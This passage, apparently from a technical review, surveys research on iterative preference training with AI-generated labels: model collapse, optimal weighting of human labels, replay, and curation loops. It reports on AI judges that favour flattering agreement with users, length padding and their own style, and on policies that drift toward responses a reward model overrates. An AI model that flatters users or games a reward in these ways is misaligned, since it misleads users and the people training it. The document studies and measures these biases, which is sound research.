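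The error can rise at first. Turgeman and Tirer simulated loops that started with 20 real points and added 10 points per round. With 90% model data, the squared error rose by 25% before it began to fall, and with 99% it rose by 62%. A preference loop that runs for only a few rounds could end before the error starts to fall.

They also measured how much accuracy the developer loses by not knowing which points are real. The loss stays bounded when model data is the minority of the pool, but grows with the pool's size when model data is the majority. At a million points and a model share of 90% to 95%, the pool contained about 1,000 times as many real points as would be needed to get the same accuracy from real points alone. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026) also considers this kind of pooled average. It shows that equal weights are not optimal at high model shares and that giving the first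 round's data extra weight can help.

Turgeman and Tirer tested the theory by repeatedly retraining a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 photographs, and the results mostly agreed with it. Image quality stayed better than at the start whenever each batch contained some real images, though it improved more slowly when the share of model-generated images was larger. With no new real images, quality never improved, but it did not deteriorate without limit. The main discrepancy was that quality eventually stopped improving when the model-generated share was large, whereas the theory predicts slow progress forever. They suggest that the simple training method or the small model may be responsible.

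All of these results depend on keeping earlier data. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies a loop that trains each model only on a new mixture of fresh and generated samples, again without labeling which is which. With 10% fresh data, the model's distribution kept spreading out as errors built up, but with 90% it remained stable.

### The best weight when the source is known

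A developer running a preference loop knows which labels came from people and can give those labels more weight in the loss. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (He, Xu and Cheng, 2025) derives the best weight for a loop that discards each round's data after using it. Each round has $n$ new human labels and $m$ labels sampled from the previous model, with $k=n/m$. The developer computes one estimate from each set and averages the two, with total weight $w$ on the human estimate and $1-w$ on the model estimate.

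The best weight follows from a short calculation. Measure squared error in units of the error from $n$ human labels alone, so the human estimate has an error of 1. The model labels carry the previous model's error, $v$, plus their own sampling noise, which is $n/m=k$ in these units. The two estimates have independent errors, so the new model's error is

$$v_{\text{new}} = w^2 + (1-w)^2(v+k).$$

The best average weights each estimate in inverse proportion to its error, which gives

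$$w=\frac{v+k}{1+v+k}.$$

Substituting this weight back into the first formula gives $v_{\text{new}} = w$, so the best weight and the resulting error are the same number. Once the loop settles down, $v$ stops changing and also equals $w$. The last formula then becomes

$$w=\frac{w+k}{1+w+k}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad w^2+kw-k=0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w=\frac{\sqrt{k^2+4k}-k}{2}.$$

He et al. obtained the same weight and final error by minimizing the long-run error over all constant weights. With equal numbers of human and model labels, $k=1$ and $w=0.618$, the reciprocal of the golden ratio.

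For 1,000 human labels and 20,000 model labels, $k=0.05$. The square root is $\sqrt{0.0025+0.2}=0.45$, so $w=(0.45-0.05)/2=0.2$. The human labels are 4.8% of the total but should get 20% of the weight, so each should count as much as five model labels. In the long run, the squared error is a fifth of what the 1,000 human labels would give alone, so the model is as accurate as one trained on 5,000 human labels, provided that the model labels are unbiased.

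The next table shows how the long-run result changes with the number of model labels. The last two columns express accuracy as the number of human labels that would give the same accuracy on their own.

| Model labels per 1,000 human labels | Human share by number | Best weight on human labels | Accuracy at best weight | Accuracy at equal weight per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 62% | 1,618 | 1,500 |
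| 5,000 | 17% | 36% | 2,791 | 1,833 |
| 20,000 | 4.8% | 20% | 5,000 | 1,952 |
| 100,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 10,513 | 1,990 |

If every label counts equally, even unlimited model labels can at most double the value of the human labels. With the best weighting, the gain has no upper limit, but it grows only with the square root of the number of model labels.

The extra information behind this gain comes from earlier human labels, since a model can't learn what people prefer from its own guesses. The developer has discarded those labels, but they shaped the previous model, so the labels it produces preserve some of their information. At a weight of 20%, the final estimate would be as accurate as one from 9,000 human labels if the model's labels preserved that information perfectly. Sampling noise in the 20,000 model labels reduces this to 5,000.

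Keeping the human labels themselves is a better form of memory. He and colleagues acknowledge that their error has a floor only because the loop discards past human data. They defend this assumption partly by noting that privacy laws such as California's can require companies to delete personal data. The next table compares four options, again assuming that round 1 has 1,000 human labels and that each later round adds 1,000 human and 20,000 model labels. Accuracy is given as the equivalent number of human labels.

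| What the developer trains on | Round 3 | Round 10 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data from every round, equal weight per label | 1,080 | 1,210 | Grows without limit, very slowly |
| The current round only, equal weight per label | 1,090 | 1,400 | 1,950 |
| The current round only, 20% weight on human labels | 1,900 | 4,660 | 5,000 |
| Human labels from every round, no model labels | 3,000 | 10,000 | Grows without limit |

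In the first two rows, discarding old data works better than accumulating it, and by these formulas it continues to do so for more than a thousand rounds. The old model labels preserve old errors, which slows the correction from fresh human labels. Accumulation is clearly better when no new human data arrives, but that result doesn't apply to a loop that collects fresh labels and gives every label equal weight.

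The last row is the best at every stage because, in this theory, labels from a model contain no information beyond the human labels they are derived from. But the theory assumes that old human labels stay as informative as new ones while the policy changes, and it leaves out anything an outside AI labeler might know.

A developer who has to discard old data should give human labels more than the long-run weight in early rounds, when the previous model is still inaccurate. Applying the same formula round by round gives them 51% of the weight in round 2, 36% in round 3 and 29% in round 4, falling toward 20%. By round 3, the model is as accurate as one trained on about 2,780 human labels, compared with 1,900 under the constant weight. He et al. also show that, with enough model labels per round, a weight chosen for the planned number of rounds can come close to the accuracy of keeping every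 human label.

He et al. proved that the formula holds for logistic regression as well as averages, as long as each round has plenty of data. It therefore also holds for Bradley-Terry scores when a response's features are fixed. They tested it on census records, using logistic regression to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. With 500 real and 500 synthetic examples in each of 100 rounds, the error was lowest at a weight near 0.618.

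This is good evidence that the arithmetic works for real features, but weaker evidence for a preference loop, because the researchers treated a logistic regression fitted to the full dataset as the truth and sampled the synthetic labels directly from the fitted model.

### Models with more parameters than labels

He and colleagues' theory assumes more training examples than parameters, but reward models have far more parameters than preference pairs to train on. *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (Garg, Bhattacharya and Sur, 2026) extends the analysis to linear regression with more features than examples. Many weight vectors then fit the data perfectly, and the paper's first method, interpolation, chooses the smallest. Each example has one fresh human label and one label from the previous model, and the developer trains on a weighted average of the two.

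The best weight on the human label is again 0.618. Having too few examples creates a second kind of error, because the data contains no information about some combinations of features. For interpolation, that error doesn't depend on the weight or the number of rounds. The weight affects only the noise, through the same formula as before.

Garg and colleagues' second method, ridge regression, penalizes large coefficients instead of fitting every label exactly. The penalty shrinks each model's predictions toward zero, and the next model learns from those predictions and shrinks them further. The human labels have to counteract this shrinkage too. In the cases they could solve, the best weight on the human labels was always at least one half. It was close to 0.618 when the penalty was weak and approached 1 when the penalty was very strong.

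This setup always has equal numbers of human and model labels, so the result concerns only how much weight each should get. It does not require people to supply half the labels. If model labels greatly outnumbered human ones, the best weight for the human labels could be well below one half, as it is in He and colleagues' formula.

Garg and colleagues also considered a loop that reuses the original human labels in every round and never collects new ones. The best weight on the human labels is then 1, so the developer should ignore the model's labels, which derive from the same human labels plus random noise. Giving the human labels a weight of 0.618 raises the noise part of the error by 17%, and a weight of 0.2 raises it to 2.8 times its minimum. Reusing the human labels stops the error from growing without limit, but in this analysis, training on the model's labels too is worthwhile only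 with fresh human labels.

A further result seems to conflict with Turgeman and Tirer's. Suppose each round has 1,000 new examples with human labels and another 1,000 with model labels, and the developer pools them and discards all earlier rounds. Garg and colleagues proved that interpolation then fails if the number of features is between 2,000 and about 2,618, with the error growing without limit even though half the labels are fresh and human.

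Interpolation is unstable when there are only slightly more features than examples. The model has to fit every label exactly with little freedom to spare, so small label errors cause large errors in the fitted weights. At 2,200 features, one part of the squared error grows by a factor of at least 2.7 every round. In Turgeman and Tirer's loop, by contrast, the model carries over at most the error from the previous round, and fresh data always removes some of it.

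The claim that any positive fraction of human data is enough therefore holds for averages over accumulated data, but not for learning in general. Discarding old data does not by itself explain the difference, because the error in He and colleagues' averages stays bounded even when the developer discards old data and weights every label equally. The failure occurs only when the fitting method amplifies errors. This is probably not typical of reward models, which have far more parameters than labels and whose training usually stops before they fit every label, but nobody has proved that they cannot fail this way.

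### Limits on the amount of model data

Other researchers have instead asked how much model data a fixed amount of human data can support. In *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) analyzed a simple language model that estimates the probability of each possible next token in a given context. Each round, the model is trained on the same $N$ original examples and $n$ new ones from the latest model. They found that $n$ should be no more than roughly the logarithm of $N$ to guarantee that the model stays close to the first one trained on the original data.

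This condition is sufficient but much stricter than necessary. With a vocabulary of 65 characters, a million original examples and a permitted deviation of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 2, it allows fewer than ten model examples. Yet even 50,000 model examples would make up less than 5% of the data, so they couldn't move the model's probabilities by more than 0.1 on this scale, whatever they contained.

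Seddik and colleagues also derived a more informative result, an exact formula for how much the model's probabilities vary. For a large $N$, it implies that the long-run squared error is at most 1.5 times the error from the original data alone, however many model examples each round adds. In the earlier example, a loop that keeps its first 1,000 human labels and replaces 20,000 model labels every round would end up about as accurate as 670 human labels, which is a real loss but far from collapse. The ratio implied by their logarithmic bound is therefore a poor guide for a labeling budget.

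Like Dey and Donoho's theorem, most of these results assume that model labels are random draws from the model's own probabilities. *Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption by letting the developer sample at a different temperature. At low temperatures, the samples over-represent outputs that were already likely. In the paper's training loop, data accumulates with a constant ratio of fresh human samples to model samples, and the guarantee requires that ratio to exceed a threshold.

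Their equations give a simple version of the threshold for two equally good responses, each of which people prefer half the time. Suppose the model gives one response a 51% chance of winning. At a temperature of 0.5, about 52% of its labels favor that response. Each model label then moves the estimate away from 50% about as far as each human label moves it back, so the estimate returns to 50% only if human labels outnumber model labels. At temperature $T$, the ratio of human to model labels must exceed $1/T-1$. One human label for every 20 model labels is enough only if the temperature is above about 0.95.

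The general guarantee is much stricter. Even at a temperature of 1, where any positive ratio works in this two-response case, it requires more than eight human samples per model sample, and the requirement rises with the number of possible outcomes. Like Seddik and colleagues' bound, it shows that a certain amount of human data is enough, but not that less would fail. The human shares that have worked in experiments are a better basis for a budget.

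The simple threshold is more worrying for actual preference loops because many AI labelers, including the one in Yuan and colleagues' loop, don't sample their labels, which amounts to a temperature of zero. At that temperature, no finite ratio of human to model labels meets the threshold. With one human label for every 20 model labels, the same equations predict that one of two equally good responses would eventually win about 98% of the labels.

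## Systematic labeler bias, which accumulation does not remove

The theorems that support accumulating data assume that each model's labels, on average, repeat its current preferences without adding to them. An AI labeler can break this assumption by introducing a new preference, such as for long answers or its own style. Keeping old data slows the growth of this bias but doesn't stop it. A constant share of human labels does stop the growth, but if that share is small, the bias can level off at many times the amount one round adds.

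### How AI labelers' choices differ from people's

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured five biases by having a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature (length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness) while changing as little else as possible. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The researchers compared the majority choice with those of four reward models and three general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, acting as judges.

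The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons. The general-purpose models chose the more agreeable rewrite about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more often than they agreed. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five strong, newer reward models and still found biases related to length, agreement with the user and overconfidence, as well as a bias toward the styles of particular models.

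The evidence that labelers favor their own work is more mixed. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that this preference disappeared when the judges didn't know whose work they were scoring. But the judges scored selections instead of generated text, to keep style out of the comparison, so the result doesn't rule out a preference for a familiar style, which is the more likely problem in a preference loop.

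Using several AI labelers removes only the errors they don't share. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), AI judges' verbosity ratings correlated with response length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. A panel of such judges would still mistake length for verbosity.

Human annotators have biases too. In a sample of the reward models' training data, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one response used list formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. Human labels can only anchor iterative training to what annotators prefer, which may differ from what would serve users best.

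### When each labeler adds to the bias

A toy model, which is not a published result, shows how a small bias can build up. The labels are ratings, as in the regression example, but the toy model leaves out random noise and tracks only the average error. People rate the first batch without bias. In every later round, the labeler's ratings are off by $b+\delta$, where $b$ is the bias inherited from the current model and $\delta$ is a fixed amount the labeler adds.

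Under replacement, the new model learns only from these labels, and its bias after $n$ rounds is $(n-1)\delta$. Under accumulation with equal batches, the newest batch is $1/n$ of the data, while the older batches average to the previous model's bias:

$$b_n=\frac{n-1}{n}\,b_{n-1}+\frac{1}{n}\,(b_{n-1}+\delta)=b_{n-1}+\frac{\delta}{n}.$$

Adding up the rounds gives $b_n=(H_n-1)\delta$, where $H_n=1+1/2+\dots+1/n$. This sum grows slowly but without limit. It reaches $1.93\delta$ after ten rounds and $4.19\delta$ after a hundred, compared with $9\delta$ and $99\delta$ under replacement.

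The error from random noise stays bounded under accumulation because round $n$ adds only $1/n^2$ to the squared error. Biases in the same direction don't partly cancel as noise does, so each round's contribution of $1/n$ adds in full.

Now suppose that people supply a share $h$ of every later batch. If old batches are discarded, the new bias is $(1-h)(b+\delta)$. It stops changing when

$$b=(1-h)(b+\delta), \qquad\text{or}\qquad b=\frac{\delta(1-h)}{h}.$$

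Accumulation has the same limit but approaches it more slowly. The table gives the bias as a multiple of $\delta$.

| Human share of each later batch | Round 10, replace | Round 10, accumulate | Round 100, accumulate | Long-run limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.00 | 1.93 | 4.19 | Grows without limit |
| 1% | 8.56 | 1.89 | 4.06 | 99 |
| 5% | 7.03 | 1.76 | 3.60 | 19 |
| 20% | 3.46 | 1.31 | 2.29 | 4 |
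| 50% | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 1 |

Over ten rounds, keeping old data reduces the bias more than adding a small human share does. Under accumulation, a 5% human share reduces the bias from 1.93 to 1.76. With that share, switching from replacement to accumulation reduces it from 7.03 to 1.76. The limit of 19 hardly matters under accumulation, because the bias would take more than a million rounds to get halfway there. If a developer discards old batches, the bias gets much closer to the limit, and keeping it small requires a far larger human share.

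Suppose, for example, that $\delta$ is a bonus of 0.1 points on the Bradley-Terry scale for an answer that is twice as long and no better. That bonus alone makes the longer answer win 52.5% of the time. Ten rounds of replacement without human labels raise this to 71%. The long-run win rate would be 87% with a 5% human share and 60% with a 20% share.

Strictly, $h$ is the human labels' share of the total weight. With 1,000 human and 20,000 AI labels, the limit is $20\delta$ if every label counts equally. He and colleagues' formula gives the human labels 20% of the weight based on noise alone, which lowers the limit to $4\delta$. The developer could also use the human labels to estimate the bias and subtract it.

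The toy model's least certain assumption is that every labeler adds the same amount of bias. A real labeler might stop rewarding length once answers are long, or it might reward length more as the policy finds new ways to pad. A fixed outside labeler would not inherit any bias, so if its ratings were always off by $c$, the model's bias would approach $(1-h)c$ whether or not the developer kept old data. Dohmatob and colleagues found a plateau equal to the square of this limit for a constant mismatch between real and synthetic labels.

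A retrained reward model can develop new errors even when its labels are correct. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) analyze a loop that retrains the reward model on the current policy's outputs. The policy moves toward responses that the reward model overrates, and these responses then dominate the next training set, so retraining can reinforce the error instead of correcting it. In tests on small networks, this was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality. The researchers propose penalizing the policy for shifting the reward model in its own favor, and report that this prevented the failure in a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B.

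### How a constant bias takes over the policy

Even if the labeler's bias never changes, its effect on the policy can grow, because each round of training makes the favored responses more common and the next round starts from the resulting policy. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) derived the long-run outcome of this process in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*.

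In their loop, a model generates $K$ candidates, a selector picks one, and the developer trains the next model on the picks. The selector can be a person or a reward model. It picks a candidate $x$ with probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, which for two candidates is the Bradley-Terry formula. If $p_t(x)$ is the probability that the model generates $x$ after $t$ rounds, then with many candidates

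$$p_{t+1}(x)\propto p_t(x)\,e^{r(x)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p_t(x)\propto p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}.$$

After $t$ rounds, the selector's preferences have been applied $t$ times. Ferbach and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to one round of standard preference training with $\beta=1/t$. Each extra round therefore loosens the limit on how far the policy can move from its starting point.

For example, suppose half of a model's responses are long and half are short, and the selector scores the long ones 0.2 points higher. The selector would then pick the long response in only 55% of head-to-head comparisons. But each round multiplies the odds of a long response by $e^{0.2}\approx1.22$, so 88% of responses are long after ten rounds and 99.8% after thirty.

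Ferbach and colleagues proved that for any $K \geq 2$, the average of $e^{r}$ rises in every round until only the highest-scoring responses remain. The size of each rise depends on how much the scores still vary, so the loop gains reward by reducing that variation. This is good for quality, though not for diversity, if the score captures what people want. The loop also maximizes any length bonus the score includes.

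*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for linear regression. In its training loop, a fixed verifier accepts or rejects each synthetic example by how well it fits the verifier's own estimate of the truth. The retrained model converges to that estimate regardless of the original data, and a stricter verifier only makes it converge faster.

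Early rounds can still improve the model, because filtering removes random errors before the verifier's bias dominates. Yi and colleagues saw this when they retrained a small image generator first trained on 500 handwritten digits. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real digits, the generator's error score fell to 21.17 by round 40, not far above the 17.56 of a generator trained on all 60,000. With weaker verifiers, progress stopped early or reversed. A loop with a mildly biased labeler can therefore look successful for several rounds, which is a reason to be cautious about short experiments like Yuan and colleagues'.

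Language models show a similar pattern for length. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AIPO*, trained Mistral-7B on preference pairs ranked by PairRM, a reward model they did not retrain. After training on pairs containing the policy's own responses, the average answer was 2,198 characters long, compared with 1,623 after training on pairs containing other models' responses. Quality was also higher, including on a measure that adjusts for length. Further rounds improved benchmark scores but made excessive length worse.

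This shows that length can grow even when the labeler doesn't inherit its predecessor's bias. PairRM's bias may not have been the only cause, though. Shen and colleagues also suspected the DPO loss, because a model's own responses are very similar and DPO forces the model to separate them anyway. Changing the loss to account for this produced shorter answers of similar quality.

### How much reference data stabilizes the loop

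Ferbach and colleagues also considered a loop that mixes the selected outputs with reference data in every round. The reference data can be real examples or outputs from the original model. In the example of long and short responses, if half of the reference responses are always long, their equation gives the following long-run results.

| Reference data in each round | Long responses in the long run |
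|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1% | 97% |
| 5% | 88% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 50% | 55% |

As in the toy model, a small share of reference data prevents the most extreme outcome but still allows a large bias. However, their general guarantee bounds the distance from the reference distribution only if reference data makes up more than $(K-1)/K$ of each round's training set for $K$ candidates, which is 50% for two candidates and 75% for four.

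The experiments used an image generator trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 photographs, with an image classifier standing in for the human selector. When the classifier selected for airplanes, the output collapsed to airplanes within ten rounds. When it selected images that it could classify confidently, whatever their class, some classes gradually took up more of the output because the classifier was more confident about them, although nobody had chosen to favor them. When two-thirds of the training data in each round was real, the classes stayed roughly equal and the average reward still rose before leveling off.

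Reference data of this kind holds the policy near a set of outputs, whereas human preference labels correct the score that the policy is trained to maximize. Reference data slows real improvement as much as it slows exploitation of a bias. Iterative DPO often lacks even this protection, because developers commonly reset its reference copy to the latest policy each round, as Shen and colleagues did.

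### Raters who disagree or change their preferences

In Ferbach and colleagues' model, all raters have the same underlying scores. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, let a response's score vary from rater to rater. Without reference data, the loop still converges to the responses with the highest average appeal, so disagreement among raters doesn't preserve variety. A small change in the raters' scores can also change which responses those are. For example, if two responses are equally popular, giving one a tiny advantage eliminates the other.

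With many candidates, the loop can also favor divisive responses, because a response's appeal is the average of $e^{\text{score}}$ across raters, and enthusiasm raises that average more than dislike lowers it. Suppose everyone gives response A a score of 1, while half the raters give response B a 2 and the other half give it a −2. The average score is 1 for A and 0 for B, and B would win only 39% of head-to-head comparisons. But B's appeal is $(e^2+e^{-2})/2\approx3.76$, compared with $e\approx2.72$ for A, so the loop ends with B. Having raters pick from a large set of candidates could therefore give a different result from showing them pairs.

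Reference data makes the outcome stable. Zhao and colleagues proved that when the reference share $\alpha$ is above the same threshold of $(K-1)/K$, the loop reaches a single endpoint from any starting model. Each round leaves at most $K(1-\alpha)$ of the previous distance to that endpoint, which is 80% with two candidates and 60% reference data. Nobody has established whether the loop always converges below the threshold. In the limit of infinitely many candidates, much smaller reference shares can be enough, so the threshold is not a general minimum.

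People may also come to prefer what a model already produces. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) model this in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, where users' preferences move a little toward the average output in each round. Without reference data, any type of output with a large enough head start can take over, and users' preferences then shift to match it, so they end up liking the output mostly because they have grown used to it.

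The researchers simulated this with a CIFAR-10 image generator and a formula in place of real users' preferences. When the simulated users initially preferred airplanes, airplanes rose from about 10% of the output to over 95% in 20 rounds. When they initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead. With 90% reference data, both runs stayed close to an even mix.

Their proof that enough reference data leads to a single outcome sets a far stricter condition than these results suggest is needed. At the selection strength used in the experiments, it would allow less than one part in ten billion of model-generated data. The researchers acknowledge that their constants are worst-case values, and the simulations are a better guide here.

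Wei and colleagues also looked for the cheapest reference data that would preserve chosen types of output. They wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to stay above 8% of the images, and they assigned these classes a much higher collection cost than airplanes and cars. Their method produced a reference set weighted toward the classes at risk.

| Reference data | Share of training set | Cost per round | Lowest share among the four classes |
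|---|---|---|---|
| Even mix of classes | 50% | 41,000 | 5.9% |
| Even mix of classes | 80% | 65,600 | 9.7% |
| Designed mix | 33% | 44,043 | 8.4% |

The designed mix and one even mix both met the target, but the designed mix cost a third less. The real saving may be smaller, because no even mix between 50% and 80% was reported, and one in that range might have been sufficient. Still, the experiment supports the idea that the human data doesn't have to resemble typical outputs and can concentrate on what the loop would otherwise lose.

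If annotators' preferences shift with the model, fresh human labels are a less independent check than they seem. Retained labels then have an advantage, because they record what people preferred before the loop influenced them.

Other models can also interfere with human feedback. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, studied two models that train on each other's outputs. In an isolated loop, selecting more of the data by human preference always improves alignment with that preference, but with two models it can make alignment worse. The selected data changes the first model, which changes the second, whose outputs then return to the first. A preference loop could have a similar problem if the policy and an outside AI labeler train on each other's data.

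### The case that self-rewarding corrects itself

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*. They prove that when a model repeatedly trains on its own judgments, the effect of a poor starting model decays exponentially with the number of rounds. They describe this as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases. If that were right, a self-labeling loop might not need human labels.

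Their result depends on how they define reward and success. The reward for a response is the log of the probability that the model gives it, so the model prefers whatever it was already likely to write. The model succeeds on a prompt if it gives its own most likely response a probability above $1-\epsilon$, for a chosen tolerance $\epsilon$. After $T$ rounds with $n$ examples each, the failure rate is at most about

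$$\frac{A+B\,q^{\,T-1}}{\gamma\,\epsilon\,n^{1/2}}, \qquad\text{where}\quad A=c^{-1/2},\quad B=\kappa_0^{1/2},\quad q=\big(1+(nc)^{1/2}\big)^{-1/2},$$

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Here $\kappa_0$ measures how unsure the starting model is: it is the average, over prompts, of one divided by the probability of the model's favorite response. The term $B\,q^{\,T-1}$ contains $\kappa_0$ and shrinks exponentially with $T$, because $q$ is less than 1, while $A$ is permanent.

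The proof assumes that the type of model can represent the best solution to each round's training problem, and that the limit on how far the policy can move is loose. It also assumes that, for every prompt in every round, the most likely response has a probability of at least $c$ and leads the runner-up by at least $\gamma$ in log-probability. None of these assumptions concerns human preferences, so they do not rule out a bias that the policy and its labeler share.

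For example, suppose the policy answers the question about red wine on a wool rug with the harmful bleach answer 60% of the time and the correct answer 40% of the time. With $\beta=1$ and unlimited data, each round squares the odds. The bleach answer's probability rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%, and exceeds 99.8% after the fourth round. The model satisfies the confidence and margin conditions throughout, and the result is a success by the theorem's criterion.

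The effect of the model's initial uncertainty decays, but its initial opinion completely decides the outcome. A model that started at 60% for the correct answer would have become equally certain of that answer. Fu and colleagues acknowledge part of this when they write that the early rounds "are not aimed at fitting an external true preference", but the theorem does not fully support their claim about bias.

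Extra rounds can at most halve the bound as written. Because $c$ is the lowest probability of a favorite response in any round, including the start, $\kappa_0$ can't be larger than $1/c$, so the decaying term is never larger than the permanent one.

The theorem still helps explain when self-training works. If a model's most likely answer is usually correct, making the model more confident in it improves accuracy without human labels. Fu and colleagues cite earlier work in which rewards based on a model's own probabilities beat trained reward models on reasoning tasks, where this condition may often hold. It is much less likely to hold for length, flattery or style, where models have been measured to differ systematically from people.

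## Keeping earlier human preferences in the training set

The cheapest way to bring human judgment back into training is to reuse labels the developer has already paid for. The proofs that accumulating data bounds error support this, at least for error from sampling noise. They don't show how often to repeat the human labels once AI labels outnumber them, or whether each round should continue from the last policy or start again from an earlier one.

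### Three ways to reuse old labels

Concatenation trains on every pair from every round. Sampling keeps the training set at a fixed size by drawing pairs at random from all the rounds. Experience replay fills a set proportion of each round's training data with old human pairs, repeating them as needed. The table compares these methods in round 10 of a loop that starts with 20,000 AI labels and 1,000 human labels and adds 20,000 AI labels in each later round.

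| Method | Pairs trained on in round 10 | Human pairs among them | New AI pairs among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | 201,000 | 1,000 (0.5%) | 20,000 |
| Sampling | 21,000 | About 104 (0.5%) | About 2,090 |
| Replay at 10% | 21,000 | 2,100 (each pair about twice) | 18,900 |
| Replay at 50% | 21,000 | 10,500 (each pair about ten times) | 10,500 |

Concatenation takes more computing time. Over ten rounds, the developer trains on 1.11 million pairs, about 5.5 times as many as if each batch replaced the last. Sampling avoids the extra computation but leaves out about 90% of the human pairs and 90% of the newest AI pairs. Replay is the only one of the three methods that stops the human share from shrinking. But it displaces new pairs, and the policy may start to memorize the repeated pairs instead of learning the preference behind them.

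A developer can also keep old labels for the reward model while training the policy mostly on new ones. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training at Meta, with new human comparisons in each. The reward model trained on all the comparisons collected so far, while DPO used mainly the latest batches, because those matched the current policy's outputs more closely. The old labels still influenced the policy indirectly, because the reward model chose the best of typically 10 to 30 responses to each prompt, and the next policy trained on the chosen responses.

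### DICE: replay in a self-labeling loop

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, tested replay in a loop they call DICE. They started with two models that had already gone through DPO, Zephyr-7B and a version of Llama 3 8B. In each round, the policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt and scored them with its own implicit reward, minus a penalty for length:

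$$\beta\,\big[\log \pi_{t-1}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{t-2}(y \mid x)\big] - \alpha\,|y|.$$

Here $\pi_{t-1}$ is the current policy, $\pi_{t-2}$ is the policy one round earlier, and $|y|$ is the response's length in characters. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses formed a preference pair. The researchers set $\alpha$ so that winners and losers had about the same average length. Without the penalty, the winners in Zephyr's first round were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losers.

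A response scores well under this formula if the latest round of training made it more likely. Without replay, the second round's scores would therefore reflect only what the policy learned from its own first-round labels. Replay adds outside labels to every round's training data, so they keep affecting the scores.

Chen and colleagues give similar reasons for replay. They considered the implicit reward an imperfect substitute for human preferences and worried that a policy trained only on its own labels would forget what it had learned in the original DPO stage. The old pairs had less noisy labels than the new ones, but their responses came from other models rather than the current policy. On 500 of Zephyr's first-round pairs, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same original preference data.

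Each round trained on 9,600 pairs. The replayed pairs came from a sample of about 10,000 pairs from the original DPO data. The best replay share was 50% for Zephyr and 10% for Llama 3. At those shares, Zephyr's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which adjusts for the judge's bias toward long answers, rose from 12.7% to 19.0% and then 20.7%. Llama 3's rose from 18.2% to 25.1% and then 27.6%.

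To indicate how much of this came from replay, the next table gives the scores at each replay share on AlpacaEval 2 and on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 technical questions.

| Replayed share | Zephyr, AlpacaEval 2 | Zephyr, Arena-Hard | Llama 3, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.9 | 17.6 | 26.9 | 39.1 |
| 10% | Not run | Not run | 27.6 | 39.1 |
| 25% | 17.9 | 16.1 | 24.8 | 33.3 |
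| 50% | 20.7 | 18.4 | 23.6 | 32.2 |
| 75% | 16.9 | 14.9 | 22.6 | 27.4 |
| 100% | 13.4 | 13.0 | 22.5 | 24.5 |

The best replay share beat no replay by at most 1.8 points, and on Arena-Hard the differences were within the margin of error. Replaying 25% was worse than replaying nothing for both models, which is hard to explain if replay consistently helps. Chen and colleagues call replay critical to the method, but these results support a much weaker claim.

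The best evidence for replay comes from the Zephyr runs. Without replay, the model scored 18.9 after two rounds, the same as after one, so the second round apparently brought no improvement. With 50% replay, the second round added 1.7 points. When the researchers removed the length penalty, replay raised the first-round score from 13.3 to 15.9, compared with a rise of only 0.15 points with the penalty. Old labels may therefore help most when the labeler has a bias that nothing else corrects. Still, the penalty alone added 5.6 points, so correcting the known bias directly worked better than diluting it.

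Garg and colleagues' regression analysis suggests that when a loop reuses the same human labels every round, the developer should ignore the model's labels entirely. In DICE, using only the human labels gave the worst results. With 100% replay, Zephyr's score fell to 4.6 in the second round, well below where it started. The regression setup doesn't include a policy whose responses change, so it misses the main advantage of the model's labels, which is that they cover the policy's current responses. Overfitting to the repeated pairs may also have contributed to the drop.

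Replay also did not prevent a decline in a third round, when Zephyr fell from 20.7% to 14.0% and Llama 3 from 27.6% to 20.6%. Chen and colleagues suspect that reusing the same prompts in every round was partly responsible.

### The replayed labels came from GPT-4

The data that Chen and colleagues replay comes from UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI labels, although they describe it as human preference data. To build UltraFeedback, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (*UltraFeedback*, 2023) drew on a pool of 17 models to get four responses to each of about 64,000 prompts. GPT-4 then scored each response for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. In the paired version used to train Zephyr, the response with the highest GPT-4 score became the winner and a random one of the other three became the loser (*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, 2024).

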